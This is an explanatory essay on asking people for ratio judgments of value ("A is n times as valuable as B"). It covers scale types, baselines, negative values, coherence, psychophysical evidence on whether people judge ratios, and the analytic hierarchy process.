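# Eliciting value judgments as ratios between pairs instead of absolute scores

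## What is a ratio judgment of value, and when does it mean anything?

A ratio judgment of value is a statement that one thing is some number of times as valuable as another. For example, someone might judge that one scientific paper is worth fifty popular books, or that preventing a death is worth a hundred times as much as doubling someone's income for a year. Anyone who divides money or effort among unlike things needs some estimate of what those things are worth, but most people who collect such estimates ask for something simpler than a ratio. Reviewers of grant applications give scores out of ten, and companies that train AI systems on human preferences mostly show a person two answers and ask which is better. Psychologists were already asking for ratios in the 1930s, when they had listeners judge the loudness of tones. Thomas Saaty later used ratio judgments as the basis of the analytic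 hierarchy process, a method for business and policy decisions that he published in 1977.

More recently, charity researchers have tried it on research. Sempere (2021), in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, presents a small web app that shows two items with the question "How much more valuable is the first option compared to the second one?" Given enough answers, the app computes each item's value relative to a reference item, whose value is 1.

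### Five ways to ask about three projects

Suppose an evaluator at a foundation has to value three finished research projects: a literature review, a dataset and a new statistical method. In her own mind, they are worth 2, 4 and 8 of some unit.

If asked for absolute scores, rating one project at a time on a fixed scale, she might give 5, 6 and 8 out of 10. These scores rank the projects and give a rough idea of how far apart they are, but they don't show what a point is worth or whether the step from 5 to 6 is as big as the step from 7 to 8. A colleague with the same opinions might start at 7 instead of 5. And after giving the method an 8, she has only two points left for a discovery a thousand times as important. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) adds that ratings in general are useful only if they aren't affected by irrelevant things, such as the range of items on offer.

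A binary comparison yields even less per question. She prefers the method to the dataset and the dataset to the review, and a hair's breadth looks the same as a factor of a thousand. (Statisticians can get more out of a large number of such choices with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds that a person picks one item over another equal the ratio of their strengths.)

For a difference judgment, the foundation asks how much more she would pay for the method than for the dataset. She answers $40,000, and says she would pay $20,000 more for the dataset than for the review. These answers measure the gaps in dollars, but they don't show how much any of the three is worth, since the gaps would be the same whether the review was worth $20,000 or $2 million. Suppes and Winet (1955) built a theory of utility on judgments about gaps in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility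 Differences*.

In ratio form, she says that the dataset is 2 times as valuable as the review, and the method 2 times as valuable as the dataset. ("Times as valuable" is clearer than "times more valuable", because some people take "three times more valuable" to mean three times as valuable and others take it to mean four times.) These ratios give the projects' relative values but not their absolute values, so the three together could be worth $140 or $14 million. They also don't show whether the projects do good or harm, which matters a lot.

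Finally, she can divide 100 points among the projects, and gives 14, 29 and 57. If she treats points as amounts of value, this is a ratio judgment about all the projects at once. But each project's share depends on which other projects are in the set. If she adds a fourth project worth as much as the other three together, the shares become 7, 14, 29 and 50, though she has not changed her mind about the review. With whole points and no zeros, the widest ratio she can express among three projects is 98 to 1.

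### What survives a change of numbers

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) provides the terms for classifying these answers. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, wrote it after a British committee had spent seven years without agreeing on whether sensation can be measured. He proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

Numbers that record only an order form an ordinal scale. You can transform them with any function that keeps the order, such as squaring positive numbers, without losing information. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is a convention. Stevens's examples are Celsius and Fahrenheit. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50 and 68. A ratio scale, such as weight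 or length, has a true zero, and only its unit can be changed.

Here are the evaluator's three values under each kind of change.

| | Review | Dataset | Method | Largest ÷ smallest | Upper gap ÷ lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Multiplied by 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| With 10 added | 12 | 14 | 18 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Squared | 4 | 16 | 64 | 16 | 4 |

Adding 10 to the values 2, 4 and 8 gives 12, 14 and 18. The ratio of largest to smallest falls from 4 to 1.5, but the upper gap is still twice the lower one. If nothing in the world determines which set of numbers is right, "four times as valuable" is meaningless, but "the upper gap is twice the lower" still has meaning. Statisticians disagree about how far Stevens's types should dictate the choice of statistics, but not about this arithmetic. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and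 Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, think the types are a poor guide.

### Utility has no zero of its own

The standard way to put numbers on preferences comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 measured how much better one option is than another by the gambles a person would accept. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson explain the method with three holiday destinations. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery of either Cardiff or Amsterdam, with the chance of Cardiff varied until she likes both options equally. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's value to her is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

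If Amsterdam is at 0 and Cardiff is at 1, Bangkok comes out at 3/4. A scale with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would serve just as well, and it puts Bangkok at 4. Cardiff is 1.33 times as good as Bangkok on the first scale and 1.25 times as good on the second, so we learn nothing about the traveller from either figure. We do learn something from the ratio of the gaps, because the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is a third of the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok whichever scale we use.

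Does "the method is four times as valuable as the review" then mean nothing? It means something once somebody picks a zero. Steele and Stefánsson make the point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*: given a privileged option with zero utility, ratios of distances from that option are meaningful. For research, the obvious candidate is a project with no effect on the world. Writing u for utility, the judgment becomes

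(u(method) − u(no effect)) ÷ (u(review) − u(no effect)) = 4.

The judgment that a method is four times as valuable as a review is a ratio of two differences in utility, each measured from the unstated baseline of having neither. Adding a constant to every utility therefore leaves the ratio unchanged. Someone who holds this judgment should be indifferent between getting the review for certain and a one-in-four chance of getting the method, with nothing otherwise. Sempere instead explains multipliers by replication. On his account, calling a paper 50 times as valuable as a book means being indifferent between the paper and 50 books, each as valuable as the original. The two interpretations are equivalent only for someone whose utility rises in proportion to the number of such books.

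The multiplier depends on the baseline. Suppose the researchers would otherwise have done something worth 1. Measured against that alternative, the three projects are worth 1, 3 and 7, and the method is now seven times as valuable as the review. If the alternative was worth 2, the review added nothing and there is no multiplier. Wedley (2007), in *AHP/ANP*, illustrates the same problem with two golf bags that weigh 3 kg and 6 kg. A person who thinks no golf bag can weigh less than 2 kg, and who judges heaviness from that point, will call the heavier bag four times as heavy, because (6 − 2) ÷ (3 − 2) = 4.

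Barzilai, whom Wedley quotes, is the harshest critic of the analytic hierarchy process on this point. Barzilai argues that nobody has established an absolute zero for preference, so ratios of preference are undefined and the method is invalid. Wedley answers that the natural zero is the point at which an option neither adds to nor subtracts from overall desirability, and that people comparing two options must be judging both relative to that point, but admits that hardly anyone tells them to. Salo and Hämäläinen (1996), in *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, prefer to interpret every ratio answer as a ratio of value differences and to word the questions to match, though they think it is unclear how far people's intuitive answers fit that interpretation.

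Barzilai's objection seems right for questions that name no baseline, but it is much weaker for questions that do, because the answer is then a ratio of differences, and such ratios are meaningful on any interval scale. Experiments are still needed to test whether people really measure from the stated baseline when they answer.

### Worthless and harmful items

Once a scale of value has a zero, values can also be negative. Some research does harm, such as a fraudulent clinical trial that misleads doctors for years. Schoner (1996), in *The Introduction of Negative Values to the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, asks how anyone could say which of two restaurants has the more valuable decor, and by how many times, when one decor is pleasing and the other revolting. Similarly, a place at 5,000 feet is twice as high as one at 2,500 feet, but it isn't meaningful to say how many times as high it is as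 the Dead Sea, which is below sea level.

If the fraudulent trial is worth −2 and the method is worth 8, the multiplier is −4, which nobody would say unprompted. Two harmful projects worth −2 and −8 give a multiplier of 4, just as 2 and 8 do, but in the harmful pair it means the second project is worse. *Relative value functions*, from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which builds estimation software, describes two people comparing two projects on clean meat. One of them suspects that such work does net harm because of its effect on insects. They can agree completely on the ratio and still disagree about whether either project should exist.

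Items worth close to zero cause a different problem. The method is 80 times as valuable as a blog post worth 0.1 and −80 times as valuable as one worth −0.1, and the ratio is undefined for a post worth exactly zero. A tiny change of mind about a trivial item can therefore move the ratio from 80 to −80, while the difference in value only moves from 7.9 to 8.1. This makes an almost worthless item a bad reference item.

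Sempere avoids these problems by assuming that every piece of research is net positive. A worse way is to convert negative values into positive ones, which was standard practice for costs in the analytic hierarchy process when Schoner wrote. For example, a buyer comparing two cars rates A four times as good as B on style, B four times as good as A on engineering, and A's cost three times as bad as B's. Style and cost each have a weight of 0.4, and engineering has 0.2. The standard practice rewrites the cost judgment as "B is three times as good on cost" and gives A 0.25 and B 0.75 on cost. The totals are 0.46 for A and 0.54 for B, so B looks about 1.2 times as good. If cost is instead counted as negative, at −0.75 for A and −0.25 for B, the totals are 0.06 and 0.14, and B is 2.3 times as good. The standard practice in effect adds 1 to each negative cost value, which a ratio scale does not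 permit.

The order survives in that example, but Millet and Schoner show in *Incorporating negative values into the Analytic Hierarchy Process* that it doesn't always. Wedley works through a case that uses a similar trick, inverting costs. An option that loses $1,000 gets a positive score, about three quarters of the score of an option that makes $1,000.

Schoner's own solution is to separate the good items from the bad ones, collect ratios within each group, and connect the groups with a single question about size: which matters more, the good decor of this restaurant or the bad decor of that one, and how many times more? This works, at least in theory, but Schoner concedes that it is cumbersome. Difference judgments don't need this workaround, because the difference between 8 and −2 is 10.

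### Coherence, agreement and accuracy

When every item has positive value and the baseline is clear, multipliers must be consistent with each other. If A is 2 times as valuable as B, and B is 3 times as valuable as C, then A must be 6 times as valuable as C. Answers that follow this rule are coherent. With three items, two multipliers determine the third, so asking for the third tests coherence. With fifteen items, fourteen multipliers can determine the rest, and the other 91 of the 105 pairs can be used as checks.

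People's answers often break the rule. In a sample run that Sempere shows, one document is worth about 50 times as much as a comment, and another is worth 100 times as much as that document, which should make it worth 5,000 comments. The direct comparison came out at about 1,000. The analytic hierarchy process has a standard index for gaps of this kind. Scores out of ten can never show one, because a single number per item has nothing to contradict, and the same goes for the 100 points. That is no credit to scores. The person's uncertainty is still there, and as Sempere argues about the related habit of comparing everything with one fixed item, a different fixed item might have produced different values without anyone noticing. (Sempere grants that a fixed item is much simpler to use.)

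Agreement is a separate matter. It is how closely two people's values match, or how closely one person's values match under two methods. Rank correlation can overstate it. If one evaluator values the three projects at 1, 2 and 4 and another values them at 1, 10 and 100, they rank the projects identically and the rank correlation is 1, but their values for the third project differ by a factor of 25.

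Accuracy is the match between the values and a known truth or an independent measure, which is seldom available for value. Suppose, though, that the projects matter only for the working hours they save other researchers, and that a count finds 2,000 hours for the review, 4,000 for the dataset and 8,000 for the method. The true ratios are then 2 for the dataset to the review, 2 for the method to the dataset and 4 for the method to the review. An evaluator who answers 10, 10 and 100 is coherent, because 10 × 10 is 100, but the answers are much too high. If two colleagues copy those answers, all three evaluators agree perfectly and are equally inaccurate. A fourth evaluator who answers 2.2, 1.8 and 5 is incoherent, because 2.2 × 1.8 is about 4, yet each answer is within 25 percent of the truth. If everyone were exactly accurate, everyone would be coherent and they would all agree, but coherence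 and agreement don't establish accuracy.

### Why multipliers call for logarithms

Suppose two people say how many doublings of a poor person's consumption are worth as much as saving one life. One says 10 and the other says 1,000, so the ordinary average is 505. If they instead say what fraction of a life one doubling is worth, the same opinions become 0.1 and 0.001. The average is then 0.0505, which makes a life worth about 20 doublings. Sempere foresaw this problem, noting that plain averages of ratios might be very sensitive to the choice of reference point.

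The geometric mean avoids this problem. For two numbers, it is the square root of their product, and for n numbers, it is the nth root of their product. Here it gives 100 doublings per life, or equivalently 0.01 lives per doubling. The geometric mean of a set of ratios always equals the ratio of the geometric means, so the choice of reference item doesn't affect the result. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a later table by Stevens that matches the arithmetic mean with interval scales and the geometric mean with ratio scales.

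Taking the geometric mean is the same as averaging logarithms and converting back. Logarithms also turn the multiplication rule into addition, so the logarithm of A's multiplier over C is that of A over B plus that of B over C. On a logarithmic scale, an answer ten times too high and an answer ten times too low are equally large errors. A commenter on *Relative value functions* describes a statistical model that assumes the logarithm of a person's answer equals the logarithm of the true ratio plus a random error from a bell curve. Under that assumption, ordinary linear regression can estimate the values. None of this works for zero or negative multipliers, which have no real logarithm.

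The geometric mean is also unsuitable for calculating expected value, though it works for combining several noisy estimates of a single quantity. If the method really has an even chance of being worth 1 review or 100 reviews, a funder who cares about expected value should count it as 50.5 reviews. The geometric mean, 10, would undervalue it about fivefold.

### The case for ratios and the case against

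The main claim in favour of ratios is that they need no shared scale. Two evaluators do not have to agree on what a 7 means, or even on a unit. *Relative value functions* illustrates the point about units with money. Measured in minutes of healthy life, the value of $1 to an average person might be anywhere from 0.001 to 100, and the value of $5 anywhere from 0.005 to 500. Someone who has only those two ranges, and treats them as unrelated, gets a ratio between 0.0015 and 17,000. Yet almost anyone would readily say that $5 is worth a little under five times as much as $1. If the same holds for research and charities, people should agree more on ratios than on scores, especially for items of the same kind.

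Ratios can also express differences of many orders of magnitude, which don't fit on a ten-point scale. This helps only if values really differ that much and people can tell. Open-ended answers also allow enormous mistakes, so when people's ratios differ by a factor of a thousand, they may really disagree or may just be guessing.

But a ratio question is harder to answer than a binary comparison, which requires only a preference. The person has to choose a baseline, estimate each item's value from it, and then divide. People may tire sooner, give rounder numbers, or contradict themselves when asked about the same pair a week later. Someone who says "three times as valuable" might only mean "clearly better", or might be measuring from the least valuable project they can think of, like the person with the golf bags. Researchers could test for this by asking about things with a known true ratio,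 such as weights or the lengths of lines, where measuring from the wrong zero would give the wrong multiplier.

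## Can people judge ratios at all?

The best evidence comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities such as weight or sound pressure relate to what people perceive. Stevens, who had classified the types of scales, went on to ask people for ratios of sensations in three main ways. In magnitude estimation, people hear one tone at a time and give each a number in proportion to its loudness, so a tone that seems twice as loud gets twice the number. In ratio estimation, they hear two tones and say how many times as loud one is as the other. In ratio production, the experimenter names the multiplier and people adjust a second tone until it sounds, say, three times as loud as the first. Magnitude estimation resembles absolute scoring in that people judge one item at a time, but the scale has no top and people are told to judge ratios.

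### Stevens's power law

In 1957 Stevens proposed that perceived intensity is a power of physical intensity:

P = c × I^b

Here I is the physical intensity, P is the perceived intensity, c depends on the units, and the exponent b differs from one kind of sensation to another. Below 1, the sensation grows more slowly than the stimulus, and above 1 it grows faster. Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents Stevens' Power Law* lists typical values, including these:

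| Sensation | Exponent | Effect of doubling the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a patch of light in the dark | 0.33 | 1.26 times as bright |
| Loudness of a tone (by sound pressure) | 0.67 | 1.59 times as loud |
| Length of a line | 1.0 | 2 times as long |
| Sweetness of sugar water | 1.3 | 2.46 times as sweet |
| Force of a squeeze | 1.7 | 3.25 times as strong |

Weights are an awkward test of whether people can judge ratios, because perceived heaviness grows as weight raised to a power of about 1.45. Someone who says a 2 kg bag feels 2.7 times as heavy as a 1 kg bag may be reporting the sensation correctly. Lines are a better test, because perceived length is roughly proportional to actual length.

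To check whether the numbers people gave meant anything, Stevens used cross-modality matching, which doesn't require people to give numbers. They instead adjust one kind of stimulus until it seems as intense as another kind, for example by turning up a light until it seems as bright as a tone is loud. The power law predicts that, with exponents of 0.67 for loudness and 0.33 for brightness, the light should rise as the sound pressure to the power 0.67 ÷ 0.33, or about 2, so doubling the sound pressure should require about four times as much light. The few direct tests of such predictions have confirmed them.

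This is good evidence that people's numbers are orderly, but it can't show that "twice as loud" means twice. If everybody squared the true ratio before answering, the exponents would be 1.34 and 0.66, but the predicted match between light and sound would be the same.

### One comparison or two?

In 1954 the psychologist Wendell Garner played listeners a soft tone and a loud tone and had them set a third tone in between. They did this once to make the loudness ratios between neighboring tones equal, and once to make the differences equal. They chose the same tone both times, even though the two tasks have different answers. If the outer tones have loudnesses of 1 and 9, equal ratios put the middle tone at 3 and equal differences put it at 5.

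In 1961, Warren Torgerson proposed an explanation: people may perceive only "a single quantitative relation" between two stimuli (quoted in Elmasian and Birnbaum, 1984) and report it whether they are asked for a ratio or a difference. If he was right, a person asked how many times as valuable a dataset is as a literature review might only be reporting how far apart the two seem in value, phrased as a ratio.

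Michael Birnbaum and colleagues tested the idea by comparing rank orders. Suppose four stimuli have perceived intensities of 1, 2, 8 and 10. The ratio of 2 to 1 is larger than the ratio of 10 to 8 (2 against 1.25), but the difference is smaller (1 against 2). Someone who makes both comparisons should therefore rank the two pairs one way by ratio and the opposite way by difference. These rankings don't depend on how people use numbers, as long as they give larger numbers to larger impressions. An experiment that compares every item with the same reference can't distinguish the two kinds of judgment, because the item that exceeds the reference by the most is also the largest multiple of it.

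Mellers, Davis and Birnbaum (1984), in *Weight of Evidence Supports One Operation for "Ratios" and "Differences" of Heaviness*, had 24 people lift eight weights between 20 and 290 grams, which hung out of sight under a table. Each person judged all 64 pairs six times as ratios and six times as differences. For 21 of them, the two sets of judgments ranked the pairs in nearly the same order. They tended to give larger ratios to neighbouring weights near the heavy end, as expected if they were judging differences rather than ratios, even though the physical ratio falls from 1.75 for the two lightest weights to 1.3 for the two heaviest.

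The clearest exception was someone who decided that there were exactly eight weights, numbered them from 1 to 8, and calculated each answer from those numbers. The answers were proper ratios of the numbers, but they hardly show that the person could perceive ratios of heaviness.

Other experiments found a single order for loudness, pitch, the darkness of greys and the likeableness of adjectives, which is the closest of these to value. For heaviness, however, Rule, Curtis and Mullin found two different orders in 1981. They gave each group of people a different standard weight, to stop the standards from influencing one another, and then compared ratios across the groups. Mellers and colleagues used the same weights and found one order when each person judged every pair. They also tried separate groups, but the ratios didn't match those from 1981. Rule's team had got about 10 for 223 grams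 against 56 and about 6 for 290 grams against 84, while the new groups gave 4.6 and 5.

Birnbaum's side seems to have the stronger argument, because people in different groups may use numbers differently. Still, it's hard to prove that two orders are identical. Birnbaum (1980) acknowledges that defending a null hypothesis is uncomfortable, and compares the situation to the Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to find the expected effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light.

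### Coherent answers that aren't ratios

People may make only one kind of comparison between two items, either a ratio or a difference. Taking logarithms turns any set of ratios into a set of differences, so Torgerson thought that choosing between them was "a decision, not a discovery". Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) argue that a wider set of tasks can settle the matter, assuming that people's perceived values stay the same from task to task. Birnbaum concluded that people compare two items by subtracting one perceived value from the other.

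The textbook chapter *Psychological Scaling with “Ratios” and “Differences”* (2016) gives the resulting formula. If two items have perceived values s and t, the answer to a ratio question is

R = a × exp(s − t) + b,

where a and b depend on the response scale. The person finds the difference and then converts it into a ratio, with equal steps of difference becoming equal multiples.

Coherent answers don't show that an evaluator has judged ratios. Suppose three research projects have perceived values of 1, 2 and 3 on a scale with no meaningful zero. One evaluator expresses each step as a doubling, and says that the second project is 2 times as valuable as the first, the third is 2 times as valuable as the second, and the third is 4 times as valuable as the first. Another evaluator perceives the same values but expresses each step as a tripling, and answers 3, 3 and 9. Both evaluators are coherent,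 but neither has judged a ratio of values, and they don't really disagree about the projects.

### When people do judge ratios

People don't always subtract when asked for a ratio. In *Judgments of Proportions* (1990), Varey, Mellers and Birnbaum showed people squares filled with black and white dots and asked for percentages, for the ratio of black dots to white, or for the difference between their numbers. The answers fitted whichever operation the instructions named. In 1975, Parker, Schneider and Kanow had also found that people used two operations when judging the lengths of lines.

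One explanation is that dots and lines have an obvious zero. Veit, in *Can people compare stimulus information by a ratio operation?*, concludes that people can compare things by a ratio only when the things are themselves differences or distances. For example, people can judge how many times as long one journey is as another, but asking how many times as far east Chicago is as Denver makes no sense without a point to measure from.

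A multiplier for value is also a ratio of two differences, so Veit's conclusion is a reason to state the baseline in the question, and perhaps to ask how many times as large one improvement is as another. It also suggests that ratio questions work better for projects whose benefits people can picture as an amount, such as hours saved, than for vague merits such as elegance. These are only guesses, because the experiments were about perception.

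More recent evidence is more favorable to ratio judgments. *Ratios and differences in perceptual comparison* (Wilson, Morton and colleagues, 2018) used a task without numbers. People saw two stimuli that differed in brightness, area or number of dots, and clicked somewhere along an unmarked bar. Feedback then showed them the correct position, which depended on the ratio for some people and on the difference for others. Both groups learned to respond accurately, with average correlations of 0.94 for ratios and 0.95 for differences. The researchers call Torgerson's conjecture false for this task. However, in about half of individual cases, the relation a person had not been trained on also helped predict their answers.

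People might have memorised where to click for each pair. Morton, Grice and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Non-symbolic estimation of big and small ratios with accurate and noisy feedback* by adding a random error to the feedback for each pair, using the same error each time the pair appeared. People's clicks followed the underlying ratios and differences and did not reproduce the errors, so they had learned a rule. They could do this whether the ratio was larger to smaller or smaller to larger, though individual results leaned somewhat towards differences. In *Spontaneous small ratio production in perceptual comparison task*, by Morton, Wilson and colleagues, 47 adults compared two lines or brightnesses without feedback or instructions on how to compare them, and their answers were still very consistent with one another.

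I would not call this a refutation of Birnbaum, because learning from feedback is different from answering a question in words and numbers.

 

People in the 2024 experiments had 336 trials with known right answers to learn from. Nobody can train research evaluators this way, because there are no known right answers for the value of a paper.

### Does "six times" mean six?

Even people who do perceive ratios might use number words loosely. In 1996 the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens worked out which patterns of answers would justify taking the words literally. One requirement is commutativity, which means that doubling the loudness of a tone and then tripling the result should lead to the same tone as tripling first and then doubling. If this holds, along with some technical assumptions, a ratio scale of loudness exists. A stricter requirement is multiplicativity, which means that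 both sequences should also lead to the same tone as making the original six times as loud in one step. The words "two", "three" and "six" can stand for the numbers 2, 3 and 6 only if this holds too.

Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) tested both requirements on themselves and eight students. Each person made every type of adjustment to a tone 15 times, mostly starting from 40 or 55 decibels. Commutativity held in 17 of 19 tests, but multiplicativity failed in 16 of the remaining 17.

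One typical listener reached 86.5 decibels by doubling and then tripling the loudness of a tone, and 86.9 by tripling and then doubling it. When told to make the same starting tone six times as loud, the listener stopped at 81.9. On average, the two-step result was about 5 decibels above the setting for "six times", and even above the setting for "seven times". To test whether the second adjustment just added another error, the researchers had two listeners first match the tone and then make it six times as loud, but the gap remained.

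In Narens's terms, a person told to make a tone p times as loud makes it f(p) times as loud, where f(p) is what the number p means to that person. For these listeners, f(2) × f(3) was larger than f(6). Ellermeier and Faulhammer estimate that doubling and then tripling the loudness brought them to about the level they would have chosen for "nine times as loud."

Karin Zimmer got a similar result in 2005 with fractions of loudness. The adjustments fitted a ratio scale, but the fractions did not behave like true numbers. For most of the seven listeners, Zimmer could not find a steadily increasing function that would translate their individual numbers into true ones. In 2021 psychologists in Darmstadt had 20 people make sounds several times as intense as lights, and lights several times as intense as sounds. Commutativity failed in 7 of 40 tests and multiplicativity in 17. This time the settings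 for "six times" tended to be higher than those reached by the two-step route, so no single correction will work for every task.

Sempere's sample run shows the same kind of gap, with a chain of two comparisons giving a much larger multiplier than the direct comparison. A single run is weak evidence, but the loudness results suggest that such gaps needn't come from carelessness or a change of mind. People may use large multipliers differently from small ones. If so, multiplying comparisons between neighbouring items could give much wider ranges of value than comparing distant items directly.

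Passing the commutativity test doesn't settle Torgerson's question either. Someone who interprets "double" as "add 10" and "triple" as "add 16" also gets the same result in either order. Narens (2006) offers a mathematical explanation of why people fail to distinguish ratios from differences in so many tasks, without assuming that their number words directly represent anything.

### Where the numbers come from

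The examples in the instructions have a large effect on the ratios people give. In the experiment with hidden weights, some people read examples that went up to "32 times as heavy" and others read examples that stopped at 4, though everyone was free to go higher. The heaviest weight was actually 14.5 times as heavy as the lightest, but the first group's average answer for that pair was 25 and the second group's was 11. Mellers and colleagues could explain both groups' answers with the same perceived weights, so the examples seem to have changed only the numbers people reported.

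Six of the eight people who saw examples up to 32 gave exactly 32 as their largest answer. In a third group, 100 meant "equally heavy" and the examples went up to 800. Everyone's largest answer there was a multiple of 100, and four of the eight gave exactly 800. People given the same instructions also differ a great deal. In the group whose examples went up to 4, the largest answers ranged from 4 to 400.

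Leaving out the examples doesn't solve the problem. In 1983 Mellers left them out and let people choose their own standards, but the ratios between their answers still depended on which other stimuli were in the set. Garner had earlier asked different groups to judge whether a second tone was more or less than half as loud as the first, with each group hearing second tones from a different range. The ranges didn't overlap, yet in every group "half as loud" fell in the middle of the range, so they can't all have been right.

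Masin and Tommasi asked people to double a sensation already so close to the end of its possible range that a true doubling was impossible. The participants did so easily and noticed no contradiction.

Earlier answers also affect later ones. Baird, Green and Luce showed in 1980 that when successive tones were similar in loudness, the previous estimate explained two thirds of the variation in the next one. People also tend to avoid extremes in whatever they control, which narrows the range of the numbers they give or the tones they set. This makes the power law's exponent depend on the method. Ellermeier and Faulhammer cite work by Stevens and Greenbaum in which ratio production gave exponents at least twice as large as those from magnitude estimation.

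Fractions cause additional problems. If the reference item is worth 10, less valuable items have to fit between 0 and 10, while more valuable items have no upper limit. Morton and colleagues describe experiments by Mertens and colleagues, who suspected that people who find it hard to think in ratios would give answers that are too extreme for the weaker stimuli. Mertens's group got different results when they asked only for ratios above 1. An evaluator of research could avoid fractions by first asking which project is more valuable and then how many times as valuable it is.

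Two people's multipliers can differ because they use numbers differently or because they disagree about value, and the multipliers alone aren't enough to tell which. Rescaling the logarithms of everyone's multipliers to the same spread would reconcile the two evaluators who used doublings and triplings for the same steps. But it would also erase a real disagreement between someone who thinks the best project is 10 times as valuable as the worst and someone who thinks it is 1,000 times as valuable.

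### Prestige and crime

Psychologists have also used these methods on social judgments, which can't be compared with a physical quantity. Hardin and Birnbaum (1990) studied job prestige in *Malleability of "Ratio" Judgments of Occupational Prestige*, and *Psychological Scaling with “Ratios” and “Differences”* describes a partial replication on the web. Cal State Fullerton's *Instructions for Ratios of Occupational Prestige* told people to answer 100 for equal prestige, 200 for twice as much, and so on up to 800. On average, they judged a physician's job 4.78 times as prestigious as a factory worker's and 2.03 times as prestigious as a college professor's.

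Taken separately, the ratio answers looked like ratios, and the answers to a separate set of difference questions looked like differences. *Psychological Scaling with “Ratios” and “Differences”* nevertheless argues that people made the same comparison in both tasks, because a single set of prestige values should explain both sets of answers. Ratio questions also have no upper limit, which makes it harder to tell which enormous answers are mistakes. In the same data, one person typed 3,333,333 for a difference question with a scale from 1 to 9, which would have raised that question's average from 2.52 to more than 22,000. That mistake was obvious because the scale stopped at 9.

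The best-known social use of magnitude estimation is in *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), by the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang. They had students, police officers and juvenile court judges put numbers on the seriousness of various offences, then used these scores to build an index of delinquency that sums the scores of all the offences committed. Critics, including Ken Pease and colleagues in the 1970s, objected to summing the scores because two thefts may not seem twice as serious as one.

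If Birnbaum is right that people subtract, the index has a further problem. Suppose raters perceive theft, assault and rape as equally spaced in seriousness. Raters who express each step as a doubling will score them 1, 2 and 4, and raters who express each step as a tripling will score them 1, 3 and 9. If a city has one fewer rape and six more thefts than last year, its total rises by 2 on the first set of scores and falls by 3 on the second. The choice of examples in a questionnaire could therefore determine whether the index rises or falls. Mellers and colleagues make a similar objection to Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, which also multiplies and adds values that come from ratio judgments.

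## How does the analytic hierarchy process turn inconsistent ratios into priorities?

The analytic hierarchy process is probably the best-known method that relies on ratio judgments. Thomas Saaty developed it at the Wharton School in the early 1970s for decisions with several criteria, such as what kind of power plant a country should build. People compare criteria and options two at a time. Their answers are usually somewhat inconsistent, and the method turns them into a single set of weights, which Saaty calls priorities. *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (Saaty, 1977) sets out the mathematics.

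### Choosing a college

R. W. Saaty (1987), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, illustrates the steps with a teenage son's choice of college. The goal, choosing the best college, is at the top of a hierarchy. Below it are four criteria (location, ambience, reputation and academics), and below them are the five colleges that had accepted him. Bigger decisions need more levels. Hämäläinen and Seppäläinen used three criteria and nine subcriteria for Finland's choice between a coal-fired plant, a nuclear plant and no big plant, and their hierarchy takes 13 sets of comparisons.

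Someone comparing two criteria says which one matters more and picks a phrase for how much more. Each phrase stands for a number: 1 for equal importance, 3 for moderately more, 5 for strongly more, 7 for very strongly more and 9 for extremely more. The even numbers in between are for compromises. The son thought ambience very strongly more important than location, so ambience counts as 7 times as important.

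Converting words to numbers this way is a weak point. Someone who calls ambience "moderately more important" than academics may not have thought of a ratio, yet the method records a 3. Saaty stopped at 9 because the psychologist George Miller had found that people can compare only about seven things at once, give or take two. But a limit on how many things people can tell apart doesn't imply that 9 is the largest ratio they can judge.

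The criteria took six comparisons, and the resulting weights were 0.49 for ambience, 0.24 for reputation, 0.21 for academics and 0.05 for location. Comparing the five colleges on each criterion took another 40. Northwestern got 0.54 for ambience, 0.24 for reputation, 0.21 for academics and 0.40 for location. Its total is the weighted sum:

0.49 × 0.54 + 0.24 × 0.24 + 0.21 × 0.21 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.39

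Swarthmore did far better on reputation and academics but got only 0.03 for ambience, so its total was 0.27. The son went to Northwestern.

### Three answers that don't fit together

Suppose an evaluator says project A is 2 times as valuable as B, B is 3 times as valuable as C, and A is 4 times as valuable as C. By the multiplication rule, the first two answers imply that A is 6 times as valuable as C, not 4. The method puts the evaluator's answers in a table, or matrix, where each entry is the evaluator's ratio of the row item's value to the column item's value.

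| | A | B | C | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.32 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The evaluator gives only the 2, the 3 and the 4. The diagonal entries are all 1 because every item is exactly as valuable as itself, and each number below the diagonal is the reciprocal of its mirror image above. Mathematicians call this a reciprocal matrix. Filling in the reciprocals halves the number of questions, but it can also hide contradictions, because an evaluator who says A is 4 times as valuable as C might not have said, if asked, that C has a quarter of A's value.

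How do we get weights from this matrix? Each row contains several estimates of one item's weight. If B's weight is 0.32, then A's should be 2 × 0.32 = 0.64, because A is supposedly twice as valuable. If C's weight is 0.12, then A's should be 4 × 0.12 = 0.48. Saaty looks for weights for which the sum of these estimates, including the item's own weight, is the same multiple of the weight in every row. In matrix form, this is

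M w = λ w,

where M is the matrix, w is the list of weights and λ is the multiple. The solution with the largest λ is the principal eigenvector, and it is the only one in which all the weights are positive.

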